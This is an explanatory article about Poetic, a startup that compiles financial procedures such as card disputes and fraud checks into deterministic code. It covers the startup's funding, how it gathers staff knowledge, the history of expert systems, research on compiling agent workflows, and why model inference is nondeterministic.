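# Poetic, the OpenAI-backed startup that turns financial procedures into software

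## What Poetic is and what it announced in June 2026

Poetic is an American software company that automates long, rule-bound office work for banks and insurers, such as fraud investigations, disputed card payments and compliance checks. Markie Wagner, a former machine-learning researcher, founded and runs the company. Its customers include the bank SoFi, the insurer AIG and Chime, which offers bank accounts through an app. Poetic was called Forge until 2026.

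The product starts from the written instructions that a customer's staff already follow. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, helps rewrite those instructions as a detailed document in plain English, and Poetic's system then turns the document into ordinary computer code. The code does the daily work, and the system uses AI again mainly when something has changed and the code no longer fits.

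### The funding round

On 10 June Poetic (2026) announced that it had raised $50 million in a Series A at a valuation of $500 million. A Series A is usually a startup's first large round of investment after its seed money. Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, OpenAI and investor Ali Rowghani's fund, First Harmonic, also took part. Poetic plans to spend the money on entering new industries and on more forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's business to build and adapt the product.

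Some coverage greatly overstated OpenAI's part in the funding. The Next Web's headline, *Poetic emerges from stealth with $50M from OpenAI to automate insurance underwriting*, implied that OpenAI provided all the money, although the article mentioned the other two big backers. *Poetic raises $50 million*, in the insurance trade outlet Coverager, listed OpenAI first among three sources of the money. Zaveri (2026) correctly reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Backs AI Startup Fielding Compliance, Underwriting Tasks* that Kleiner Perkins led and OpenAI participated.

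The size of OpenAI's investment is not public. It was probably well under half of the round, but this is a guess based on the lead investor usually investing the most in rounds like this. Wagner's remarks weakly support this guess. When the hosts of TBPN, a daily technology talk show, asked her on launch day who had invested besides Founders Fund, she named Kleiner Perkins, First Harmonic and a smaller firm, Genius Ventures. A day later she gave theCUBE, a technology interview programme, much the same list, again leaving out OpenAI.

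Forge Global's *Poetic IPO* gives the most detailed breakdown of the round. Forge Global is a marketplace for shares in private companies and has no connection with Poetic's old name. The page divides the $50 million into $45.24 million of one class of share at $26.70 each and $4.76 million of another at $2.05. It lists the same six investors under both classes (the four that Poetic announced, plus Genius Ventures and 515 Ventures), so it doesn't show how much OpenAI invested either.

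Some of Poetic's shares went for a thirteenth of the going price, and the usual reason for such a discount is that the buyers invested earlier. Early backers often put money in before a startup has set a share price, and that money converts to stock at the next round on terms fixed long before. If that happened here, Poetic already had nearly $5 million of the $50 million and raised about $45 million in new cash. Forge Global lists no separate seed round, which fits this explanation. But the same page wrongly describes Poetic as a builder of consumer brands, so its figures may also be unreliable.

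OpenAI was already a backer before June. Forge's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement from about February 2026, listed OpenAI and Founders Fund as the company's backers. OpenAI could therefore hold some of the cheap shares, some of the expensive ones, or both. The advertisement also suggests that Poetic had not avoided publicity entirely during its "stealth" period.

### Wagner and the company's history

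Wagner told TBPN that she got into AI in middle school by reading too much science fiction, mainly *Dune*. She later did research at Stanford and worked on machine learning at Google and at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. By her account, she realised one Friday that the things she had built did not matter much, and she dropped out the following Monday.

Wagner left for a Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 over two years if they pause college and work on a project of their own. The Thiel Foundation announced her fellowship in February 2023 and listed her project as Delphi Labs, an advisory and research firm in applied AI. Wagner has said that at first she wanted to find out what people in very old industries did all day and why software had not taken it over, not to start a technology company.

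Wagner went to see the work and did some of it herself, in North Carolina among other places, beside people who had done it for decades. Much of it consisted of following operating procedures, which are a company's written instructions for recurring jobs. A procedure can run to 200 pages, she told theCUBE, and experienced staff also follow many unwritten rules. Programmers had tried to automate these jobs, but their code kept breaking when a button moved on a screen or somebody renamed a spreadsheet column. Wagner concluded that the work needed something that could adapt like a person and still give the guarantees of code. She did not think the language models of the time were good enough to build it, so she waited and asked researchers she knew to tell her when they were.

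In Kleiner Perkins' *Poetic* (2026), the partner who led the Series A gives a similar account of the wait and recalls backing the company at the seed stage, while Wagner was finishing her last consulting job. Wagner says Founders Fund led that seed round. Coverager and Forge Global both give 2023 as the founding year, which is also the year of the fellowship.

Poetic says it reached an eight-figure run rate in 2025 with four employees, and Kleiner Perkins says it became profitable that year with the same four. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a single month with about $830,000 of revenue is enough to reach $10 million, the lowest eight-figure number. The company may therefore have taken in less than $10 million during 2025.

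The figure of four employees applies mostly to 2024. In a job advertisement published before it changed its name, Forge wrote that it had grown to "millions in revenue" with a team of four throughout 2024, and that it had 22 people by the end of 2025. Both accounts can be true if the company hit its eight-figure rate early in 2025 and hired afterwards. By May 2026 Forge had 34 staff and wanted more than 80 within six months. Many of the new posts were for people who would work directly with customers, so the company stays involved after selling its software.

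### Agents, code and a sandwich

Poetic sells its product as an alternative to AI agents, and understanding the contrast requires two terms, "token" and "model call". A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and model providers charge by the token. A model call is one request to a model while a process is running. Asking a chatbot a simple question typically takes one call and few tokens.

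An agent uses many more tokens. It is a language model that receives a goal and decides its own steps each time it runs, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Every step usually takes another call to the model, which usually has to reread much of what has happened so far, so the tokens add up on a job that lasts for hours. In a report on a startup that wants to make such agents cheaper to run, Fortune (2026) wrote that businesses' AI bills had tripled even though the price of a token had fallen.

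Poetic's system works out how to do a task once, saves the answer as code, and then runs that code with little AI involved. Wagner says this takes a tenth of the tokens. Wagner told theCUBE that the software is like someone following a sandwich recipe, whereas an agent decides whether to add lettuce and tomato each time it makes a sandwich.

Programmers call this kind of code deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same steps and output. An agent may handle two identical cases differently. Wagner told TBPN that over a long job, an agent that decides what to do as it goes will eventually make a mistake.

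The recipe comparison is a good one, but recipes have two weaknesses. A recipe with a mistake in it produces the same bad sandwich every time, and a deterministic program with a wrong rule applies that rule to every customer it covers. To correct such mistakes, Poetic relies on its customers' experts, who look at the results and fix the English document behind the code. Recipes also can't adapt when an ingredient runs out. Wagner readily acknowledges this problem, which defeated older attempts at automation, and Poetic addresses it by having AI rewrite the code when a screen or data source changes.

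### The work, and a disputed $40

Poetic's work includes underwriting, card disputes and fraud investigations. In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover someone, on what terms and at what price, or a lender decides on a loan. A card dispute begins when a customer tells the bank that a card payment was wrong, perhaps because the goods never came or the customer never made the payment. In a fraud investigation, staff examine a payment or an account that may involve theft or deception, and the bank may lock the customer out of the account until they finish.

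Two other jobs exist largely because the law requires them. Anti-money-laundering monitoring means watching customers' transactions for signs that someone is disguising the proceeds of crime, and reporting suspicious cases to the authorities. Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, establish who a customer is when the bank opens an account and periodically afterwards.

For example, a bank customer finds a $40 payment on her card statement to a shop she does not recognise, and tells the bank that she never made it. An employee gathers records to check when the payment went through, whether someone tapped the card in a shop or typed its number into a website, and whether she has paid this shop before or disputed other payments. The answers may be in several unconnected systems, and the employee copies them from one screen to the next.

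Then the employee applies the rules. The customer must have reported the payment in time. Different American rules cover debit and credit cards, so the employee must check which kind was used. If the bank refunds small sums without a full investigation, the employee needs to know the limit. Some of the relevant facts may not be in any manual. An experienced colleague might know, for instance, that this shop bills under the name of its parent company, and that customers often fail to recognise a purchase they did make.

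Finally, the employee decides whether to refund the $40, refuse, or try to recover the money from the shop through the card network, and writes to the customer with the outcome. The work isn't intellectually difficult, but an employee can't spend long on it before the case costs the bank more than the $40 in dispute, and a large bank has many such cases.

An agent given the bank's manual and a goal could handle the dispute by working out which records to open and which rules to check. It would have to work this out again for the next $40 dispute, adding another bill for tokens. With Poetic's approach, code opens the same records in the same order for every dispute of this type and compares the amount with the bank's limit, without using AI. Wagner told theCUBE that everything that can become code does. Some steps may not fit into code. Reading the customer's message is likely one of them,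 since she may have taken three rambling paragraphs to explain that the payment could have been her son's.

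## How Poetic learns a company's written and unwritten rules

Before its software can settle a $40 dispute, Poetic has to learn how the bank's staff settle one, and much of that is in their heads rather than in the manual. Wagner said on launch day that a customer might hand over 100 pages of documentation for its biggest process, knowing that they cover only 20% of it.

Wagner's estimates of how many rules are unwritten vary a lot. *Return on Tokens (ROT)*, an essay she co-wrote for the newsletter Not Boring, mentions about 3,000 unwritten rules and sub-rules. She told theCUBE of 10,000 in one answer and of tens of thousands in another. The count depends on what one calls a rule, so these figures are best read as "a great many". *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) provides better evidence that some knowledge goes unwritten. In its survey of 1,039 American workers, over 80% said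 they had know-how about dealing with clients and managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials.

### From the manual to a working draft

Poetic first asks a leader at the customer to pick one procedure where automation would make a big difference. The customer then uploads whatever operating procedures, training videos and past cases it has. Poetic's system goes through them and drafts the AI operating procedure, the step-by-step English document behind the code.

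The system turns this draft into code and runs it, even though the draft still has many gaps. The customer's experts review the results and correct the errors they find. Their corrections go into the document, the system writes new code, and the loop repeats until the results reach what Poetic calls production quality. Running an incomplete draft early makes sense because people who can't list the rules they follow can often spot a wrong answer at once. In Wagner's example, an expert points out that a threshold is actually a million, not 10,000.

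Engineers also sit beside the staff in the offices where the work happens. Wagner says they ask "What did you just do?" and "Why did you do that?" hundreds of times.

Suppose the bank with the $40 dispute immediately refunds anything under $50 because an investigation would cost more, but nobody wrote this rule down. The manual requires staff to investigate every payment a customer doesn't recognise. The first draft follows the manual, so the code collects the records for the $40 payment and puts the case in an investigator's queue. A disputes specialist reviewing the results marks this as wrong and explains the $50 limit. A new line goes near the top of the document, and on the next run the customer gets her refund without an investigation.

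The specialist is right about this case, but her rule may be wrong. Perhaps the limit applies only to a customer's first claim in a year, and she didn't mention that condition because she never has to think about it. Under the current document, someone could dispute a $49 payment every week and get the money back every time. An engineer might catch this by asking why the limit exists, or another expert might when a repeat claimant appears in a later batch.

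*SynAct* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with a method for improving agents through expert feedback. One decision can reveal a mistake without showing whether it recurs, so the method collects many cases in which two attempts at a task turned out differently and shows them to the expert together. The expert counts how many cases each kind of mistake explains and writes a short general rule. A disputes specialist who saw 30 small claims side by side, some from repeat claimants, would be more likely to remember the exception.

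### The engineers on site

People do much of this work. Wagner writes that most of Poetic's team are engineers who spend weeks at a time in customers' offices, in places such as Nebraska and Providence. Many used to work at Palantir, a data-software company known for sending its engineers to customers. One Forge job advertisement was for a single person to write code, build the automations, run the rollout and look after the customer relationship. Wagner says the people who do best at this understand business as well as AI, since even good software is useless until the customer reorganises its work around it.

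Wagner has also said that the learning stage now looks more like data labelling, in which people mark examples for a system to learn from. Experts increasingly give their corrections directly to the system, with fewer long calls. This passes some of the engineers' work to the customer's best staff. It probably reduces the engineers' share, but not by much, given Poetic's hiring plans.

### What went wrong with expert systems

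In the 1980s people called this job knowledge engineering. The engineers built expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules taken from human specialists, and they ran into the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that experts often couldn't say what they based their judgements on, and that even when they could, turning their words into formal rules took a long collaboration with engineers.

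*BC Protocol* (2026) lists several ways the engineers got knowledge out of people. They held interviews with preset questions, asked experts to think aloud while doing a task, or went back over a difficult decision to reconstruct the reasoning. Wagner's engineers are doing something very similar when they ask "why" hundreds of times.

One of the best-known expert systems was XCON, which checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose from many components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out necessary ones. Employees called technical editors caught these mistakes by hand, and many attempts to automate their job had failed. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used the editors' knowledge to build a system of about 750 rules, which they delivered in 1980.

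DEC then had to keep the system running. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, that nobody in the maintenance group knew the language it was written in. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from the university to take over. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for such work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

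XCON was still a success. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page from Middlesex University, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. But it kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON was getting harder to change, so DEC had developed a new programming language and was writing its successor in it.

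Expert systems also did serious work in finance, so Wagner exaggerates a little when she says that code hadn't been able to touch these procedures. American Express used one called the Authorizer's Assistant to help decide whether to approve card purchases. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, reported in the early 1990s that the system did the work of 700 people. Expert systems could earn a large return for a company willing to pay to build and maintain them.

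### Does AI remove the bottleneck?

Language models mostly solve the problem of capturing written knowledge. They can turn a large body of text into formal rules, which no program could do until recently. They can also write the code, so a bank doesn't have to train its staff in an obscure programming language as DEC did.

The hard part is learning what nobody has written down. In *Agentic software development hypothesis*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, proposes that any coding task with a complete specification will become trivial, then raises the objection that few meaningful tasks have one. Poetic's customers don't have complete specifications, which is why its engineers go to Nebraska. AI has made the engineer's half of the old job much faster, but the expert's half still takes weeks of sitting with people.

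*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that if-then rules could capture only the shallowest and most regular layer of expertise, so better interviewing wouldn't have saved expert systems. If this is right, Poetic faces the same limit in every step it turns into code. That limit matters little for a $40 dispute, where most of the work is shallow and regular, but a good deal more for deciding whether a large and unusual claim is fraudulent.

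### How well models extract procedures

Researchers have tested models on documents, recordings, past cases and interviews, though none of these tests involved Poetic's system. In *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs* (2025), Garg, Zeng and colleagues at JPMorgan used a model to turn operating procedures into decision trees. They checked the logic with formal planning methods and had a language model judge whether anything was missing. These checks are useful, but a tree that matches the manual can still differ from what staff do.

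*FM SO.P* (2026) reports much less success with a model trained specifically to understand procedures, which passed only 48.3% of a benchmark covering seven fields, including banking. But the model was small, and leading models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about Poetic.

*OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) tested procedures built from recordings of experts doing five jobs in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power systems. Given only a plain instruction, three models completed one, two and three of the five jobs. With the procedures, each model completed all five. But a job counted as complete if the model managed it once in three tries, which is too low a standard for a bank's fraud investigations. The experts also had to type in some rules that no screenshot would show.

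The most encouraging result for Poetic comes from maths tutoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave 320 conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each conversation ended in a child's mistake and came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model wrote down the steps the experts seemed to be following. The researchers compared these with a three-step guide that an earlier team had made by interviewing four expert tutors.

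GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes using each guide. The guide drawn from past conversations beat the interview guide by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. In a second experiment, 456 human novices got one of four guides or no guidance. The guide drawn from past conversations narrowed their gap to the experts by about half a point more than the interview guide did. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, that guide was no better than the interview guide, so the advantage seems to have come from the past conversations.

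However, the gains were mainly in how caring the replies sounded. The two guides did not differ statistically significantly in usefulness in either experiment. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although the researchers compared its scores with those of human tutors and repeated the analysis with other models. The study supports the idea that past cases contain rules that experts don't mention in interviews, but it gives much less reason to think that a model will find a bank's $50 limit.

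*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of interviews in which a language model questioned simulated employees to work out what a table of data meant. It recovered everything in 94.9% of 864 runs. But the employees were also language models, which could state any fact they had when asked. The test therefore left out the original difficulty, that real experts often can't state what they know.

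Interview questions written by a model can also be incomplete. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) found a model's questions broadly comparable with human ones, but at least one left out something an expert would naturally have included. A session with a mammography expert took an hour, which the paper describes as close to the best case, with a cooperative expert and a well-prepared interviewer.

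### Where the learning stage can fail

If one specialist refunds anything under $50 and another stops at $25, both will correct the same document, and the later correction may overwrite the earlier one. In Wagner's essay, a "process lead" decides how a process should run, and would presumably have to settle these disagreements too. Settling them might help the bank, since it has been treating customers differently depending on who handled the case.

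Rare cases are harder to learn because there may be no example to correct. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 disputes, a set of 1,000 past cases has about a one in ten chance of containing it. A bank with half a million disputes would see it about 50 times. An experienced employee might remember the last one, but only if somebody asks about it.

The past decisions may also be wrong. Staff might have refunded doubtful claims for a month to clear a backlog, and a system learning from that month could mistake the refunds for policy. Bias is a more serious version of the same problem. Golibersuch (1995), describing an early automated system, noted that mortgage underwriting relied heavily on individual experience. New laws had by then defined certain practices as discriminatory, and a system that learned from the old files could have picked up those practices along with the expertise. Writing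 the rules in English helps because a reviewer can read a rule and remove it, though a discriminatory rule based on postcodes may look harmless.

Finally, Poetic asks people to teach software that may replace them, and some will hold back what they know. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals complete a simulated work task and then decide whether others could reuse their expertise. Thirty of the 31 asked to share it with human colleagues agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share it with AI systems. Participants worried about being replaced and losing control of what they knew. The difference is large, although the sample is small and nobody in it worked in fraud or underwriting.

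A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a 2026 version of *Labor as Capital* with 971 participants, half of whom watched a video explaining that records of their behaviour could train AI. Of those who watched it, 41% turned down $10 for their past survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. Cullen and colleagues argue that holding back is rational because what a worker reveals today strengthens the employer's position in the next pay negotiation, and the employer can't see what the worker has left out.

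Poetic's feedback loop is quite vulnerable to employees withholding what they know, because it depends on a customer's most talented staff, who have the most knowledge to protect. They can withhold it without refusing any request. If a specialist doesn't mention the $50 limit, the bank gets a process that looks correct but investigates every $40 dispute.

Giving people credit might help. Song and colleagues' participants expected to be more willing to share if they got credit and kept control. A large consulting firm is now testing the effect of credit on its own employees, who can train AI coworkers on what they know. Half of them get recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so, according to the trial's registration, Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers*. The trial runs until July 2027.

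## How English instructions become code that runs the same way each time

After a bank's experts have corrected the AI operating procedure, Poetic's system turns it into code a computer can run. Poetic built its own programming language for this and has published very little about it. Kleiner Perkins describes the result as "deterministic, near-tokenless execution". Wagner argues that AI should be a compiler and not a runtime. A compiler turns instructions into code once, before the work starts, and the runtime then carries out the work for each case. Wagner wants the runtime to be plain code.

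The most specific description comes from a job advertisement, in which Forge told applicants that they would use a new English programming language that mixes structured control flow with unstructured English instructions. Control flow determines the order of a program's steps, which steps repeat, such as once for every payment, and which run only under certain conditions, such as when the amount is under $50. The unstructured English is presumably everything else, such as "check whether the customer's explanation is plausible".

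Poetic's system could translate that sentence into code in advance, or send it to a language model every time a case reaches that step. Forge didn't specify which. Wagner later told theCUBE that a run uses "almost no tokens", which suggests that some steps still call a model, because a process without model calls would use none and Poetic would surely advertise that. But those few tokens could also come from AI repairing the code. The advertisement is also older than the company's new name, so the language may have changed.

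Poetic hasn't published a sample program, named the models it uses or stated what share of a typical process becomes code. The kind of code the system writes isn't public either. It could be a common language such as Python, or a list of steps that only Poetic's own engine can run. *Agentic Compilation* (2026), a paper on automating websites, describes the second kind. The difference would matter a lot to a bank that wanted to leave Poetic and keep its automated processes.

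Programming languages that look like English have existed for decades. *Linguine* (2025), which introduces a new one, mentions AppleScript, Apple's language for automating a desktop computer. AppleScript programs are easy to read, but the language silently converts data from one type to another, which often surprised the people writing them. *Linguine* therefore allows only a subset of English with exactly defined meanings. Poetic seems to accept much freer English and to rely on experts to catch bad translations. If a procedure says to "refund small claims promptly", the code needs a number for "small", and someone has to check that number.

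### The disputed $40 in ten steps

Here is how the $40 dispute might look as an English program. The steps are invented, and a real bank would need many more.

1. Read the customer's message and note which payment she disputes and why. (may need a model)
2. Fetch the record of that payment. (code)
3. Compare the date of the claim with the deadline for that type of card. If the claim is late, send it to a specialist and go to step 10. (code)
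4. Count the customer's earlier claims in the past 12 months. (code)
5. If the payment is under $50 and she has no earlier claims, refund it and go to step 10. (code)
6. Fetch her past payments to this shop and to any company with the same owner. (code)
7. Read the shop's letter and note whether it proves that she made the purchase. (may need a model)
8. Judge whether her story fits the records. (may need a model)
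9. If the shop has no proof and her story fits, refund her and reclaim the money from the shop. If the shop has proof and her story conflicts with the records, refuse. Otherwise, send the case to a specialist. (code)
10. Record the decision and send her the standard letter for it. (code)

As pseudocode, which is a sketch of a program for human readers, the same procedure might be:

```
claim   = MODEL reads message -> payment_id, reason
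payment = fetch_payment(claim.payment_id)

if days_since(payment) > deadline[payment.card_type]:
    outcome = "specialist"
elif payment.amount < 50 and earlier_claims(customer, months=12) == 0:
    outcome = "refund"
else:
    history = fetch_payments(customer, same_owner(payment.shop))
    proof   = MODEL reads shop_letter -> yes / no / unclear
    story   = MODEL judges message, payment, history
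                     -> fits / conflicts / unclear
    if proof == "no" and story == "fits":
        outcome = "refund and reclaim"
    elif proof == "yes" and story == "conflicts":
        outcome = "refuse"
    else:
        outcome = "specialist"

save_record(claim, payment, outcome)
send_standard_letter(customer, outcome)
```

If this is the customer's first claim in a year, she gets her $40 back at step 5, and the case takes one model call, to read her message. The case would need no model calls if the bank's app had asked her to pick the payment from a list and tick a reason. So the number of model calls depends partly on how the bank collects information, which Poetic's engineers may be able to change.

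A $400 dispute would need all three calls. Most people would agree on whether a letter contains proof of purchase, but step 8 requires judgement. A programmer could replace it with code, for example by treating the customer's story as false if they have paid the shop three times before. That rule would be cheap to run and consistent, but unfair to some customers. Wagner's principle that everything that can become code does become code doesn't address whether the bank should accept such a rule, because almost any judgement can become code if a cruder one is acceptable.

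When the pseudocode uses a model, the model has to choose from a short list of answers, and ordinary code determines what happens next. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement in an example about a health insurer deciding whether to pay for a drug. A model extracts a few facts from the patient's notes, such as a diabetes diagnosis and body mass index, and code applies the coverage rules to them. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), code also determines when to call a model, and the model works out how to do the small task it receives.

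### Agents, interpreters and compilers

An agent would receive all ten steps as text, along with the goal of settling the dispute. It might follow them exactly, fetch the payment history before checking the deadline, or skip the history because the answer looks obvious. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) measured how much the steps vary by giving models written procedures from 13 areas of business. The smallest of the four models used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, and 44 for one procedure. Larger models probably vary less, and some of the variation is harmless, but a supervisor can't easily check a process that has 44 versions.

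A second possibility, which OpenProse uses, is to write the procedure as a proper program in English and have a model interpret it on every run. In *Genie Lessons from Genie Sessions*, Beck talks to one of OpenProse's founders and uses OpenProse to build a service that shows the tides and weather before a coastal walk. The programmer states what each part of the program requires and what it must deliver, and an AI agent such as Claude Code connects the parts and does the work. Such a program is easy to change because only the English needs editing. But each run uses tokens, and the result depends on how the model interprets the text on that run.

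More structure helps a capable model. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned a simulated bank's procedures into pseudocode for models to follow when dealing with customers. On 125 tasks, one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded 70.4% of the time with the original text and 86.4% with the pseudocode. It reached 92.8%, or nine failures in 125, when software showed it only the part of the program it was working on. But the reliability of an English program depends on the model that interprets it. Weaker models did much worse with this last method; GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from 75.2% to 48.8%.

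When instructions are compiled, the model does its work before the first customer arrives. It may still misread step 5 while translating it, but people can look for the mistake and test the code before anyone depends on it. However, the finished program covers only what somebody thought to include. Poetic's system mostly compiles its instructions, though a model would interpret any English instructions left for run time, as it would an OpenProse program.

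### Experiments with compiling once

Researchers have built several systems in which a model writes the code for a workflow once, and the code then runs with little or no help from a model. These systems are the best public evidence on whether Poetic's general approach works, although their tasks are simpler than a fraud investigation.

Trooskens and colleagues, most of whom work at the company XY.AI Labs, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a written specification and had it fill in short functions inside templates that people had already tested. Before use, the code had to pass checks for security, correct syntax, running without errors, and giving the right answers on examples. They first tested the method on 400 tasks in which a program must choose the right function and supply its inputs. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, and running it took none. Asking the model directly took 552 tokens per case,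 so compiling used fewer tokens overall after about 17 cases.

The compiled programs did 384 of the 400 tasks correctly. The other 16 ran without an error message but gave wrong values, and only the last of the four checks caught them. A bank can run that check only if it already has examples with known answers.

The second test was much more like office work. It used 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, from hundreds of sellers with different layouts. Code that relied only on fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right. When the code called a model to read each field, it got 80.0% right, the same as the model alone. The code still controlled the order of the work, but it now needed the model for every invoice. Trooskens and colleagues think that most real workflows combine code and model calls like this, which is probably true of disputes too. The first test's zero tokens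 per case is therefore the best case for a bank, and most processes will use more.

*AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks in smartphone apps into programs. An agent did three examples of a task while the system recorded its actions. A model then rewrote each action so that it no longer depended on the exact layout, for example by looking for a box labelled "password" instead of tapping a fixed position on the screen. Another model combined the recordings into one program and tested it on the examples. If the program failed, the agent took over from the point of failure, and the model used the agent's actions to correct the code.

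They tested the programs on 116 types of task, using GPT-5:

| Method | Tokens per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 142,500 | 74.1% |
| Compiled code alone | 6,200 | 70.7% |
| Compiled code, with the agent as a backup | 30,600 | 75.9% |

With one test per type of task, the code completed only four fewer tasks than the agent, and the combination completed two more. These differences are too small to rank the methods by accuracy, but the code used far fewer tokens. It still used 6,200 because it sometimes called a model to find a button or read a page. In a version with GPT-4.1, success fell from 51.7% to 32.5% when the model had to write the program without a recording of an agent doing the task. This supports Poetic's practice of collecting past cases and sitting beside the staff.

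But compiling often fails. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried it with three small, cheap models on seven kinds of task, including adding contacts, editing spreadsheets and posting comments. Only 11 of 20 attempts succeeded, meaning that the program completed all three of the examples it came from. Stronger models would probably succeed more often. The successful programs recovered the cost of compiling after 1.4 to 15.5 uses, not counting the cost of failed attempts.

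Six of the successful programs ran on smartphones, and Ming and colleagues gave each of them 30 new inputs. The programs succeeded in 178 of the 180 runs, while agents given the same inputs succeeded in 157. Most of this difference comes from one calendar program, which succeeded all 30 times while the agent succeeded 14 times. The other five programs covered just two kinds of task and succeeded in 148 of 150 runs, compared with 143 for the agents. Compiled code therefore seems at least as reliable as an agent once it has passed its tests, but the comparison leaves out every task for which compiling failed.

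### What determinism gives a bank

The most obvious benefit is that two customers get the same decision if their cases match in everything the code checks. Rerunning a case also gives the same decision, but only with the same data. Suppose an auditor reruns the $40 dispute through the same code a month later. The original dispute is now on record as an earlier claim, so the program skips the quick refund and starts an investigation. To reproduce a decision, the bank has to save the code and the facts that the code used.

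Determinism also makes testing much more informative. A bank can run the program once on a payment of $49.99 and once on a payment of $50.00 and know what it will always do with each. An agent that passes a test may fail the same test tomorrow. If it makes a particular mistake in 1% of runs, the bank would have to run that case about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

The code can also leave a complete trace of each case: the deadline it applied, the number of earlier claims it found, and the line that produced the refund. That line is the actual rule, and it will apply to the next customer as well. An agent can keep a log too, and may include its reasons, but those are more text from the model, and nothing ensures that the agent will act on them next time.

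All of this holds for one version of the code. A model translates the English instructions, so the code can come out differently each time. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a system for turning written rules about data access into code, notes that translating the same rule twice may produce two different but valid programs. If an expert's correction adds a line about deadlines, the rewritten code could also handle refunds differently, unless Poetic keeps the untouched parts fixed or tests everything again.

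### Why a model can change its answer at temperature zero

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which one it picks. A bank could try to get the same repeatability from an agent by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but in practice the text often varies between runs.

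*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The answers varied mainly because the server's load varied.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does an enormous number of additions for each token.

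Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. To save time, the chips split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two possible tokens are almost equally probable, the change in rounding can affect which one ranks first. The same customer dispute could therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the server.

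One changed token usually changes the rest of an answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same prompts and found that they often matched for hundreds of tokens, then quickly diverged after the first difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that the number and type of chips also affect the output. Outputs varied most in models that reason at length before answering, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

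Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the chips add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix also slowed the model, so a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Engineers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Gond and colleagues found that the slowdown could still reach 56%, and that a single request for repeatable output slowed every other request in the batch. *CoRun* (2026) describes a newer method that processes 15% to 324% more text than the original type of fix in the same time.

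Repeatable agents are therefore possible and getting cheaper, but their repeatability applies only to identical prompts, which limits its value to a bank. Two customers with the same kind of $40 dispute have different names and describe it in different words, and any of those differences might affect the model's decision. Step 5 of the program uses only the amount and the number of earlier claims, so it applies the same rule to similar customers, which is more valuable to the bank than identical text.

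### Wrong in the same way every time

Suppose the program counts earlier claims by card number, because the bank's system stores them that way. When a customer reports a payment she didn't make, the bank cancels her card and sends her a new one. Her next claim is the first on the new card, so the count is zero and she gets another quick refund. The count will be zero every time for any customer whose card the bank replaces after each claim.

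This program is deterministic. Its trace shows that it checked for earlier claims, and it passes any test that uses a customer with only one claim. If the bank handles half a million disputes a year and 2% of them are small repeat claims that it should have investigated, the error produces 10,000 refunds that break the bank's policy, or $400,000 at $40 each. A person would probably become suspicious on seeing the same name again. An agent might notice the replaced cards only some of the time.

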